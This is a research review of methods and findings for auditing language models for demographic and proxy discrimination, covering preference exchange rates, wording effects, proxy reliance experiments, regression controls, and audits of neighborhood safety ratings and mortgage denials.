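Race, sex, religion and nationality are not neutral categories, so these results mainly show what the method can detect. The category closest to an ordinary occupation is agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Nearly all the models ranked ICE agents at or near the bottom. GPT-5 valued legal immigrants about 33 times as highly as ICE agents, and Claude Haiku 4.5 valued undocumented immigrants about 7,000 times as highly. An auditor would still need to know the agents' race and sex to tell which protected group, if any, such a preference would hurt.

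The choice of label had a large effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" above every other immigration category and "illegal aliens" below every category except ICE agents, although the two labels describe largely the same people. The outcome described in the prompts also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued white people about half as much as others when the prompts concerned years of healthy life, a much smaller gap than when they concerned terminal illness. When the prompts described deaths, it valued Middle Eastern people below white people, though many answers to those prompts were unusable.

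### The dispute over wording

A commentator who reran part of the original experiment argued that models were answering a different question from the one the researchers had in mind. The original prompt might offer 600 Christians saved from terminal illness as one option and 500 Muslims saved as the other. It never states that choosing one group means the other will die. The commentator added that information to each option, which greatly reduced GPT-4o's preferences:

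| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | With the deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The commentator attributed the preference to the model treating the options as news. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so hearing that a Nigerian patient has recovered is good news. Hearing the same about an American patient might suggest an unexpected outbreak in the United States. A model could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing Americans less.

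The paper's lead author replied that the prompts were meant to compare states of the world against a normal baseline. He thought the malaria example didn't apply, because people everywhere get terminal illnesses. He added that spelling out the deaths describes different states of the world, so the scores need not stay the same. He agreed that the models have no single set of values that holds in every context. He also reported that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

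Whichever explanation is right, the numbers in the table are a strong reason not to treat an exchange rate as a fact about a model. An employer's prompt will differ from the original wording much more than the commentator's did. The rankings were more stable, and GPT-4o still placed Nigerians above Japanese people and Japanese people above Americans. The October 2025 results are also limited evidence about models that reason before they answer, because reasoning affects the results and arctotherium could not afford to test those models with it.

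Mazeika and colleagues checked that their scores stayed similar across seven languages, several phrasings, different option labels and prompts full of unrelated computer code. The correlations were high, but a high correlation is easier to achieve when the outcomes are very different from one another. A model will probably score an asteroid strike below a free kayak in any wording, which is little evidence of whether a narrower gap between two nationalities would remain if the wording changed.

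### Do elicited preferences predict behavior?

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the scores also predict answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time, which shows that the scores apply beyond answers of A or B. However, the questions are still hypothetical.

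Zhou and Ackerman instead tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving people of a certain nationality, if the model's entry won. Each model did each task once for an outcome it had scored high and once for an outcome it had scored low. Other models then judged the two entries without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

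Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with chance. The judges could tell better work from worse, because entries written after an explicit instruction to try hard won 76.8% of their comparisons. Offering to fund something harmful made the work worse. Zhou and Ackerman let the models reason only in the essay task, where it didn't help the entries written for preferred outcomes.

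This is strong evidence against treating the scores as desires. It is weaker evidence against discrimination, because a model that screens applicants can favor developers without a motive, by making the same comparison it made in the test. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and others in which preferences predicted the models' advice about donations and which requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. So elicited preferences may carry over better to tasks where the output is a choice or a recommendation.

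Even then, the match can be poor. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to preference questions to predict the final round of several economic games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would end up with. Their accuracy for the partner's money and for the environment varied by game and model.

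Questionnaires about racism are a worse guide. Jung and colleagues compared the models' scores on a standard racism scale with the housing advice they gave. The prompts described a white or Black person moving to one of ten large US cities and asked the model to recommend five neighborhoods from a list of 20. The researchers rated each neighborhood by income, rent, unemployment and similar measures, then calculated how much better the recommendations were for white users. The correlation was negative, so models with lower racism scores tended to give more unequal advice.

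A likely reason is that developers train models to reject openly racist statements, and that training doesn't carry over to requests for housing advice. The correlation is imprecise because the comparison covers only 16 models, many of them closely related. It is still enough to show that a good questionnaire score isn't evidence that a housing chatbot is safe.

### Different cues for the same group

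An auditor testing whether a model's advice depends on who the user is also has to choose how to reveal the user's identity. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways: a first name, a dialect, a history of earlier conversations and an explicit label such as "Black male". They sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for advice about health, salaries and legal problems where the user's race and sex should make no difference.

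How a cue changed a model's answers from prompt to prompt depended more on the type of cue than on the group. The changes from the same type of cue for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98, while the changes from different types of cue for the same group had a correlation of only about 0.66.

The choice of cue often changed the conclusion about bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the model appeared to favor Black users with one cue and white users with another, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An audit that used a single cue would have found a different direction of racial bias from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time.

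Tonneau and colleagues found two reasons for this. Some cues give the model little information about race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users in 99.3% of cases from an explicit label but in under 2% from conversation history. Cues also carry information other than race, such as how formal or complex the writing is. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its responses differed by dialect more than those of the other two models. An auditor who finds that names have no effect therefore can't conclude that race has none.

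### A protocol for occupations and neighborhoods

These results suggest a procedure for auditing preferences among neutral categories:

1. Choose a specific decision, such as which of two tenants to accept, and a broad list of categories. Include common occupations or neighborhoods as well as those with extreme group shares.
2. Ask about each pair in both orders, several times, and report any difference between the orders.
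3. Use several wordings of the question and several names for each category, such as "janitor" and "cleaner".
4. Let the model answer that it has no preference, and report how often it does.
5. Fit a score to each category, and check the scores against choices left out of the fitting.
6. Regress the scores on each category's group composition.
7. Repeat part of the test inside a realistic task, and check whether the same categories come out ahead.

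Letting the model decline to choose can change the result substantially. Suppose a model comparing developers with aides chooses developers 20% of the time and has no preference the other 80%. If the auditor discards the neutral answers, developers have a win rate of 100%. If the auditor counts each neutral answer as half a win for each side, their win rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60%. The second figure better predicts what the model would do if it split its neutral cases evenly.

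For occupations, the regression in the sixth step might be:

- score = *α* + *β* × (share of women) + *γ* × (typical pay) + error

If *β* is −0.8, an occupation that is 90% women scores 0.56 lower than an equally paid occupation that is 20% women. With the variances from the earlier example, the model would choose the mostly male occupation about 71% of the time. For neighborhoods, the share of residents in a racial group would replace the share of women, and rent or crime rates might replace pay.

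The regression is worth running both with and without pay. Without pay, *β* measures how much lower the model scores mostly female occupations overall, which matters for the size of the group gap. Adding pay tests whether the difference remains among jobs that pay the same, but this second estimate of *β* can be unstable because pay and the share of women tend to be correlated. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), which studied models' preferences among names, numbers and cities, warns that a regression can shift weight from one feature to another that is closely correlated with it.

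The sample size for this regression is the number of categories, no matter how many prompts the auditor runs. With 15 occupations, two or three unusual ones could determine the slope. As a simple check, the auditor can shuffle the scores among the occupations thousands of times and count how often the resulting slope is as steep as the real one. Neighborhoods need more caution because adjacent ones are often similar, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

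## How can a biased preference be told apart from a sound inference?

Suppose a hospital's language model ranks one patient ahead of another, and the order reverses when an auditor changes only where one of them lives. This shows that the model uses neighborhood, but not whether it should. The neighborhood could provide real information about the patient's health, or the model could be reacting to a label that has no bearing on it.

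Audits often check only whether a detail changes the model's answer. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, varied 32 details about emergency patients, each in a positive and a negative version, and interpreted the resulting changes in severity ratings as discrimination by proxy. The changes alone can't establish discrimination, because some of the details may be relevant to a patient's health. Better evidence of error is Zhang's finding that certain words tended to change the ratings whether the wording was positive or negative, which suggests that the models reacted to the presence of a word more than to its meaning.

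### Dislike, inference and mistaken belief

Economists classify discrimination by its source. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker described in 1957, an employer dislikes dealing with members of a group and treats them worse for that reason. In statistical discrimination, the employer has no such dislike but can't observe how productive an applicant will be, so uses the group's average as a guide. Some economists call this "efficient discrimination", because the employer makes the best guess that limited information allows.

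That description assumes the employer is right about the averages. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, add the case of an employer who relies on a mistaken belief about a group average. They mention people who think most Floridians are old because Florida has more old people than other states. A language model could plausibly learn the same kind of error from text that emphasizes what is distinctive about a place.

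A paired test can't show whether a recruiter is applying a harsher standard or acting on a mistaken belief. Suppose that developers and home health aides do equally well on a skills test. One recruiter knows this but demands ten extra points from aides. Another holds everyone to the same standard but wrongly believes that aides will score ten points lower than their applications suggest. Both reject the same aides. Bohren and colleagues reviewed nearly three decades of discrimination research in ten economics journals and found that 61.9% of the papers distinguished taste-based from statistical motives, but only 6.7% allowed for mistaken beliefs in their analysis. A researcher who assumes that beliefs are accurate will wrongly conclude that the second recruiter also holds aides to a higher standard.

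Better information about individuals can help show whether a preference comes from beliefs or dislike. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a theoretical result that discrimination based on beliefs shrinks as evidence about the individual becomes more accurate, while discrimination based on dislike need not. An auditor could therefore add a reliable skills score to every application. If the model's preference for developers then shrank, the model had probably been using occupation to guess at skill. To check whether that guess was accurate, the auditor would still need data on how well developers and aides do the job.

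### When accuracy is no defense

The law often forbids statistical discrimination even when it is accurate. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made women pay 14.84% more into its pension fund than comparable men, because women live longer on average and so collect pensions for longer. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the department in *Los Angeles Department of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978). It accepted that the generalization was true, but many individual women would die sooner than the average man, and they would have paid extra without collecting a pension for longer. Title VII protects individuals and has no exception for group differences in cost.

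Chief Justice Burger disagreed. An employer can test whether a particular woman is strong enough for heavy work, he argued, but nobody can know how long she will live, so group statistics are the only reliable information. The majority's view prevailed again in *Arizona v. Norris*, where the U.S. Supreme Court (1983) rejected a plan that took equal contributions from men and women but paid women smaller monthly pensions.

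*Manhart* concerned a rule based on sex itself. A model that guessed aides were women and then applied a true generalization about women would come close to what the department in that case did, although it would still be unclear whose intent counts. If the model instead marked aides down because they have less programming experience, the employer could argue business necessity, and the accuracy of the inference would matter a great deal. It is therefore worth measuring how much weight a neutral category deserves.

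### An audit with a known right answer

Wu and Xiao designed an audit for this purpose. They compare a model's reliance on a field with a predictive reference, meaning the weight that the available evidence supports giving to that field. The main version works as follows:

1. A program generates simulated patients, each with a true risk score and twelve numeric fields. Eight task fields always contribute to the risk. The other four are proxies, whose values shift with a hidden group that the model never sees. The researchers decide how much the proxies contribute, which can be nothing.
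2. The prompt gives 80 example patients with their risk scores, followed by two new patients. The model chooses which of the two should have priority.
3. The researchers show each pair with one patient's proxy fields set to the values that patient would have in one group, and again with the values for the other group. Everything else about the two patients stays the same, and each version appears in both orders.
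4. They calculate how much the swap changed the model's choices.

The result is a difference between two percentages:

- reliance = share of choices for the patient with one group's proxy values − share with the other group's values

If a model chose the patient 60% of the time with one set of values and 39% with the other, its reliance would be 21 percentage points. Each condition used 99 pairs of patients, ranging from near ties to clear differences in risk.

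Wu and Xiao put the same swaps to two references. One is the true rule that produced the risk scores, which shows what a decision maker with full information would do. The other is a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 examples, which shows what a competent statistical learner could have concluded from them. If *X* holds the examples' fields, *Y* their risk scores and *I* is the identity matrix, the weights this learner estimates are:

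- *θ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + 0.25 *I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*Y*

The term with 0.25 pulls the weights slightly toward zero, so chance patterns among 80 patients have less effect. Like the language model, the learner starts with no information about which fields are irrelevant and has to learn this from the examples.

When the proxies contributed nothing to risk, the learner's average reliance on them was zero. The language models' average reliance was about 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Wu and Xiao repeated the test for DeepSeek and Qwen on two newly generated populations, with and without examples, and found excess reliance every time.

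They then raised the proxies' contribution in steps until the learner's reliance reached 23 points. A model that followed the evidence would have increased its own reliance by about as much. To measure the response, they fitted a line:

- model's reliance = *α* + *γ* × learner's reliance

A slope *γ* of 1 means that the model adjusts as much as the learner, and 0 means that it doesn't adjust at all. Pooled across the models, the slope was about 0.05, so a rise of 23 points in the learner's reliance went with a rise of only about one point in the models'. GPT-5.6 Terra adjusted more when Wu and Xiao measured it again, with two responses to each prompt, but its slope was still only 0.28. These are its results from the repeat:

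| Learner's reliance | GPT-5.6 Terra's reliance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| 4.0 | 26.3 | 22.3 |
| 13.1 | 31.3 | 18.2 |
| 23.2 | 28.0 | 4.8 |

Nearly identical reliance on proxies can therefore be a serious error in one setting and about right in another. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the proxies predicted nothing, so almost all of it was unwarranted. In the other setting it was 21 points, close to the learner's 23, but DeepSeek had not adjusted to that setting. An auditor who tested only the second setting would have approved the model, and one who recorded only the size of the change would have seen little difference between the two settings.

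Measuring accuracy would not have exposed the problem either. In one condition, the models' reliance on the proxies differed by 16.7 points, while their accuracy differed by about two. Qwen's accuracy rose by 15 points as the proxies became predictive, but it would have risen by about 12 points even if Qwen's choices had stayed the same, because the new rule agreed with those choices more often.

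Eighty examples ought to be enough to override a model's background knowledge, even though the fields had names like those of biomarkers, for which a high reading can reasonably be taken to mean illness. When Wu and Xiao built examples in which no proxy had any linear correlation with risk, and named the proxies after neighborhood and occupation measures, Sonnet still relied on them by 15.7 points. A better defense of the models than background knowledge is that the regression had an advantage, since it correctly assumed from the start that risk was a weighted sum of the fields. Wu and Xiao also didn't test people, so doctors reading the same numbers might make similar mistakes.

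### Why the models leaned on useless fields

One explanation is that the models took higher numbers to mean greater need. To test this, Wu and Xiao divided each proxy into four ranges and labeled the ranges either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both sets of labels carry the same information, and the proxies again contributed nothing to risk.

| Model | Reliance with ordered labels | Reliance with arbitrary codes | Difference (95% interval) |
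|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

All four models relied more on the ordered labels than on the unordered codes, although DeepSeek's interval includes zero. How the labels are displayed can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's reliance on the codes was still about ten points. Auditors can still easily test for a display effect by replacing an ordered field with unordered codes and checking whether reliance falls. Wu and Xiao suggest starting with income bands, credit tiers and area deprivation scores, since these have an obvious direction and often track group membership. A model might rely more on a neighborhood's deprivation score than on its zip code, even if both carried the same information.

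The names of the fields mattered too. When the prompt contained no examples and the proxies predicted nothing, giving the proxies neighborhood and occupation names instead of biomarker names lowered reliance on them by between 6.6 points (DeepSeek) and 20.7 points (Sonnet). Developers may have trained the models to be careful with such fields. But one of the new names was "community health index", and a high value would suggest less need for treatment, so the models may instead have been responding to the names' meanings. The effect did not last in Sonnet, whose reliance on the fields with social names rose from about zero to 18.6 points when the prompt contained 80 examples.

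### Hospital records and the Medicaid control

Wu and Xiao also ran the audit on real patients, using records that US hospitals collected between 1999 and 2008. Sonnet had to choose which of two discharged patients to call first. A rule based on nine clinical fields determined who had the higher risk of readmission. The proxies were the patient's insurer and admission route, which the rule did not use. The researchers used race only to work out which insurer and admission route a similar patient of the other race might have had.

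Swapping these categories changed Sonnet's choices by 0.2 points across 1,200 pairs, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. The learner's reliance was 1.3 points, and the difference was not statistically clear. This result offers limited reassurance, because the swap left both categories unchanged for 821 of the 1,200 patients and rarely moved anyone into or out of the group with Medicaid (the public insurance program for people with low incomes) or no insurance. The small change is also consistent with the idea that models read too much into fields with a natural order, which insurers lack.

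Wu and Xiao added a control that always changed the insurer from the private Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid, and they rewrote the rule so that being on Medicaid raised a patient's risk. The new rule justified a reliance of 10.4 points, but Sonnet's was 40.3, almost four times as much, so the model was clearly able to use the insurer field. The control can't explain the near-zero result in the first test, because it used larger changes and different combinations of categories. Still, that result is only weak evidence that Sonnet ignores insurance.

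### When a control is a product of discrimination

Wu and Xiao knew how much weight each field deserved because they had written the rules. With real applicants, nobody knows the true rules. An auditor can still change one field in a prompt and see how the model responds, but has to use records of real people to estimate how much that field should matter. This usually involves a regression, which compares people who are alike in certain other respects, called controls.

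Using too few controls causes omitted-variable bias. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of loan officers who consider applicants' payment history. If that history correlates with race but is missing from the researcher's data, a regression can suggest discrimination where there is none. Controlling for everything on record causes other errors.

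A control variable may itself result from discrimination. Suppose supervisors promoted women less often than equally good men, and a model now recommends bonuses according to job grade. Women get the same bonus as men in their grade, so a regression that controls for grade shows no gap, even though the biased promotions leave women with less overall. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains that controlling for a step between cause and effect leaves only the part of the effect that bypasses that step. Controlling for such a step usually understates discrimination.

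Whether this is an error depends on the question. Someone who wants to know only whether the model adds to the earlier unfairness should compare people in the same grade. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) similarly defines discrimination at a single stage, such as the decisions that follow an arrest, and relates that definition to disparate treatment.

Even at a single stage, earlier decisions can distort the comparison by determining who is in the data. If police arrested Black people on weaker evidence than white people, prosecutors who charged both groups at the same rate would look fair while treating Black arrestees more harshly than the evidence warranted. If police instead arrested white people on weaker evidence, fair prosecutors would charge a smaller share of them and could look biased against Black people.

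Dropping a suspect control variable does not always solve the problem. Job grade, for example, may partly reflect skill, so a regression without it could attribute real differences in skill to discrimination. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) shows that in studies comparing changes over time, it is hard to justify either including or dropping such a control.

The outcome used to check a preference can itself be biased, just as a control can. If supervisors rate women unfairly low, an auditor who relies on their ratings could wrongly conclude that a model's preference against mostly female occupations is sound.

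### When a control hides the disparity

Included-variable bias arises when a regression controls for something that tracks a group but has little to do with the purpose of the decision. The legal scholar Ian Ayres illustrated it with *Griggs*. A regression that controlled for high school diplomas would have shrunk the racial gap at Duke Power, but the workers were challenging the diploma requirement itself.

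Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, work through a simplified version, in which a company promotes only employees with diplomas and favors the more experienced among them. With 200 employees of each race, the figures could be:

| | White employees | Black employees |
|---|---|---|
| With a diploma | 150 | 50 |
| Promoted | 75 | 25 |
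| Promotion rate among those with a diploma | 50% | 50% |
| Promotion rate overall | 37.5% | 12.5% |

Black and white employees have the same experience. A regression that controls only for experience finds the 25-point gap, while one that also controls for the diploma finds no gap. The second regression correctly shows that the company treats Black and white employees with the same diploma status alike, but it badly understates disparate impact.

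Neighborhoods raise the same problem. US lenders once refused mortgages in minority neighborhoods, a practice called redlining. Jung and colleagues point out that a regression controlling for the borrower's neighborhood would show no racial discrimination in redlining, because neighborhood was how the lenders discriminated. But neighborhood can carry legitimate information, and leaving it out then causes omitted-variable bias. Ayres proposed including such a variable but capping its weight at a justifiable level, which is hard to determine in practice.

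Jung and colleagues let the outcomes set the cap. They first use everything on record, including race, to estimate the risk that the decision is supposed to address. Then they compare decisions about people from different groups with the same estimated risk, using no other controls:

- log-odds of the decision = group term + *g*(estimated risk)

The function *g* allows decisions to depend on risk in any reasonable way, and the group term measures the disparity that risk can't explain. As in Wu and Xiao's audit, a field counts only to the extent that it predicts the outcome.

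They applied the method to 2.2 million occasions on which New York police stopped a pedestrian between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person is carrying a weapon, and they frisked 44% of the white people, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people they stopped. The choice of controls changed the size of the disparity considerably:

| Controls | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic people, relative to white people |
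|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk, except hair and eye color | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | about 2 |

The full set of controls included details such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but were poor predictors of a weapon, so controlling for them hid much of the disparity. Controlling only for risk made the disparity larger than the raw figure, because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be carrying weapons (2.7%, compared with 1.5% of Black people and 1.7% of Hispanic people).

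The method depends on the risk estimates, which could be wrong if officers noticed things they didn't record. Jung and colleagues therefore checked what would happen if an unrecorded factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and they still found a disparity. To apply the method to a model that screens tenants, an auditor would need records of who paid the rent, but landlords have those only for people they accepted.

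A simpler approach is to compare the outcomes of decisions without using controls. If approved Black borrowers repay more often than approved white borrowers, the bank may be holding Black applicants to a higher standard. But Jung and colleagues show that this test can mislead. Suppose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance, and the bank lends to everyone whose chance is above 90%. Approved Black borrowers then repay more often, even though the bank held both groups to the same standard.

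### When segregation leaves nothing to compare

A regression can compare similar cases from two groups only if the data contain them, and in a segregated city they may not. Suppose a model gives safety ratings of 9, 8 and 7 to mostly white neighborhoods with 10, 20 and 30 crimes per 1,000 residents. All the mostly Black neighborhoods have about 60 crimes per 1,000, and the model rates them 2. A regression that assumes a straight line would extend the trend from the white neighborhoods, predict a rating of 4, and show a racial penalty of two points.

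But the model's ratings might fall faster at high crime rates, whoever lives there, and no mostly white neighborhood has enough crime to test this. If the ratings instead leveled off at high crime rates, the same straight line could hide a real penalty. Too little overlap in crime rates between mostly white neighborhoods and others can therefore produce an error in either direction, and the regression's output may not show it. This is a concern for any study of a city as segregated as Chicago, which Nguyen and Lin examined alongside Los Angeles.

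An auditor can check how much the groups overlap before running the regression. In the hospital data, Wu and Xiao found that only 2.5% of the substituted records had a combination of insurer and admission route with less than a 1% chance of occurring in the other group. That share would probably be much higher for home addresses.

An auditor can use invented cases to test what the model responds to, but not whether its inferences are accurate. For example, asking the model to rate an invented, mostly white neighborhood with 60 crimes per 1,000 residents would show whether it penalizes race or crime. It wouldn't show whether applicants from such a neighborhood would repay a loan. For that question, the auditor can restrict the comparison to the range of crime rates where both groups appear, and should then say that the conclusion doesn't extend to neighborhoods outside that range.

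## What do audits find about neighborhoods?

The strongest evidence on neighborhoods comes from the safety ratings that Nguyen and Lin collected for Chicago and Los Angeles. All seven models they tested rated mostly Hispanic neighborhoods of Los Angeles as less safe than other neighborhoods with similar crime rates. Audits of mortgage decisions and housing advice have also found racial differences, but most of those audits gave the model the neighborhood's racial makeup or the user's race, so they are weaker evidence of discrimination by proxy.

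### Safety ratings with and without the name

Nguyen and Lin identified each neighborhood by name, by latitude and longitude, and by both. If a model's ratings were based on how dangerous each location was, they would be much the same in all three cases. Six of the seven models gave nearly the same rating to every set of coordinates in Chicago, with a standard deviation of at most 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. When the prompt gave the name, the standard deviation was between 0.20 and 1.67 points. For the seventh model, GPT-4o, the standard deviation was 0.67 points with coordinates and 1.49 with names.

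The names carried real information. In both cities, neighborhoods with more recorded violent crime tended to get lower ratings, although for one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, the link in Los Angeles was too weak to rule out chance. Hiding the names to prevent bias would therefore also remove most of the accuracy.

Names also lowered ratings most in Chicago neighborhoods with many Black residents and Los Angeles neighborhoods with many Hispanic residents. The Chicago data can't show whether crime explains this, because the share of Black residents and the violent crime rate have a correlation of 0.75 across the city's 77 community areas. A model that responded only to crime would therefore produce much the same ratings as one that responded only to race. When crime and income were controlled for, six of the seven models showed no clear penalty for Black neighborhoods.

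Nguyen and Lin also tried to pair areas at least 40% Black with areas at most 25% Black that had similar crime rates. Chicago is so segregated that they found only eight pairs. Four of the models rated the areas with more Black residents lower on average and three rated them slightly higher, but none of the differences was statistically clear. So it is unclear whether the models penalize Chicago's Black neighborhoods more than crime rates explain.

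In Los Angeles, crime and the share of Hispanic residents are much less closely linked, and that share ranges from 4% to 92% across the 109 neighborhoods. Nguyen and Lin could form 28 pairs, each with one neighborhood at least half Hispanic and one at most a quarter Hispanic. Crime rates within a pair differed on average by about 9 violent crimes per 1,000 residents. They also ran a regression on all 109 neighborhoods, controlling for crime and income.

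| Model | Correlation of ratings with violent crime | Average gap within the 28 pairs | Change in rating per standard deviation of Hispanic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.40 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.58 | −0.76 | −0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.38 | −1.24 | −0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.19 | −0.44 |
| GPT-4o | −0.73 | −1.87 | −0.49 |
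| DeepSeek V4 | −0.70 | −2.30 | −0.52 |

Every figure in the last two columns is statistically distinguishable from zero. If two neighborhoods have the same crime rate and income, but one is 11% Hispanic and the other 78%, they are about 2.6 standard deviations apart (one standard deviation is about 26 percentage points). The regression implies that GPT-4o-mini would rate the second about 2.6 × 0.44 = 1.1 points lower. Nguyen and Lin calculate that crime alone makes roughly the same difference between that model's ratings of the city's safest and most dangerous neighborhoods.

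Nguyen and Lin didn't match the pairs on income, so some of the gap within them may be a response to poverty. The regression controls for income but assumes that ratings change linearly with it. Neither method accounts for street lighting or how busy the streets are at night, which also affect how safe a walk is. Still, the penalty appeared in every model with both methods. When the prompts gave only coordinates, the gap within pairs disappeared in six of the seven models and shrank to 0.34 points in GPT-4o.

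### Could the crime data be to blame?

Recorded crime partly reflects where police patrol, so a model might have learned to rate heavily policed areas lower whether or not they were violent. To test this, Nguyen and Lin compared homicide, which nearly always enters the records, with offenses that police mostly discover themselves, such as trespassing. All seven models gave lower ratings to Los Angeles neighborhoods with more homicides when the rate of these other offenses was held constant. At a given homicide rate, neighborhoods with more police-discovered offenses did not get lower ratings.

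This suggests that the models' caution follows violence more than policing. The evidence is limited, because the two rates are highly correlated in Chicago (0.89) and the Los Angeles records leave out drug and vice offenses. If people in mostly Hispanic neighborhoods report a smaller share of assaults to the police, those neighborhoods are more dangerous than the records show, and the true penalty is smaller than the measured one.

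In one of two further experiments on GPT-4o-mini, Nguyen and Lin paired each neighborhood's name with the wrong city. For example, they asked about "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles", although Englewood is in Chicago. The new ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the originals. Nguyen and Lin conclude that the ratings depend on the name and not the place. The model may instead have recognized Englewood and ignored the wrong city, as a well-informed person might.

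In the other experiment, the prompt stated how each neighborhood's crime rate ranked within its city. If the model had been using ethnicity to guess at crime, the stated rank should have made that guess unnecessary. In Chicago, the correlation between the name's effect on the rating and the share of Black residents weakened from −0.50 to −0.33. In Los Angeles, the correlation with the share of Hispanic residents went from −0.59 to −0.68, and mostly Hispanic neighborhoods still got lower ratings than their stated crime rank would explain. So a housing website can't assume that adding crime statistics to its prompts will remove the penalty.

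The results also held when Nguyen and Lin accounted for how well known each name was, using Wikipedia page views and how often the name appears in a large collection of training text. They tried ten versions of the question, including one about renting and one about a child walking alone. The direction of the effect stayed the same in every model that gave usable answers, but the smallest model rated every neighborhood the same on four versions.

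Six of the seven models date from 2024. The seventh, DeepSeek V4, came out in 2026 and had the largest gap within pairs, so these results give no sign that newer models are free of the problem. In Los Angeles, the models that most accurately identified which part of the city each neighborhood was in also had the strongest link between the name's effect and the share of Hispanic residents. This relationship was weak in Chicago, and seven models are too few to establish a trend.

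Nguyen and Lin needed models whose probabilities for each possible answer were available, and they asked in English for a single number with no explanation. A current chatbot that reasons first or looks up crime reports might answer differently.

### Mortgage decisions

*Hidden in the Reasons* uses 8,373 home loan applications from California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas, all of which real lenders had turned down. Each came from a census tract, a small area that the Census Bureau uses for statistics, with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The researchers showed each of four small models two versions of every application, one with details of the real tract and one with details of a tract in the same metropolitan area that was at least 70% white and had a similar income level. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same.

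The largest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the versions with a white tract. That is a difference of 20.6 percentage points, or about 77 extra denials across 373 applications. The approval rates were 45.3% and 66.0%, a ratio of 0.69, below the four-fifths threshold.

These gaps are between neighborhoods, and the gap between ethnic groups would usually be smaller. If 60% of Hispanic applicants and 10% of white applicants lived in tracts like these, and the model treated everyone in a tract alike, the composition gap would be 0.5 and the preference would produce a group gap of 0.5 × 20.6 = 10.3 points.

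A model can treat neighborhoods differently even when it approves their applications at the same rate. US lenders must tell rejected applicants why, and applicants use those reasons to decide what to fix or dispute. Mistral 7B denied 20.9% of the New York applications from Hispanic tracts, and the same share when the tract was changed to a white one. But when it denied both versions of an application, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the original and 2.56 for the version with a white tract. It included "other", which gives an applicant no information, in 51.3% of those original denials and 7.7% of those with a white tract. That comparison involves fewer than 80 applications, but the model cited "other" significantly more often for minority tracts in 11 of the 15 combinations of state and group.

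Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model trained further for financial work, gave credit history as a reason more often for minority tracts in 7 of the 15 combinations, although the prompts contained no information about credit history.

The researchers then tried three extra instructions. One told the model to be fair and obey the law on equal credit, another told it to ignore the neighborhood's demographics, and the third gave it the role of a fair lending examiner. The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points.

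| Extra instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Be fair | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore demographics | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore demographics roughly halved its gap, but no instruction helped all four models. Telling the model to act as an examiner widened the gap in three of them. With the general instruction to be fair, minority tracts got vague "other" denials significantly more often in 35 of 60 combinations across all four models, up from 20.

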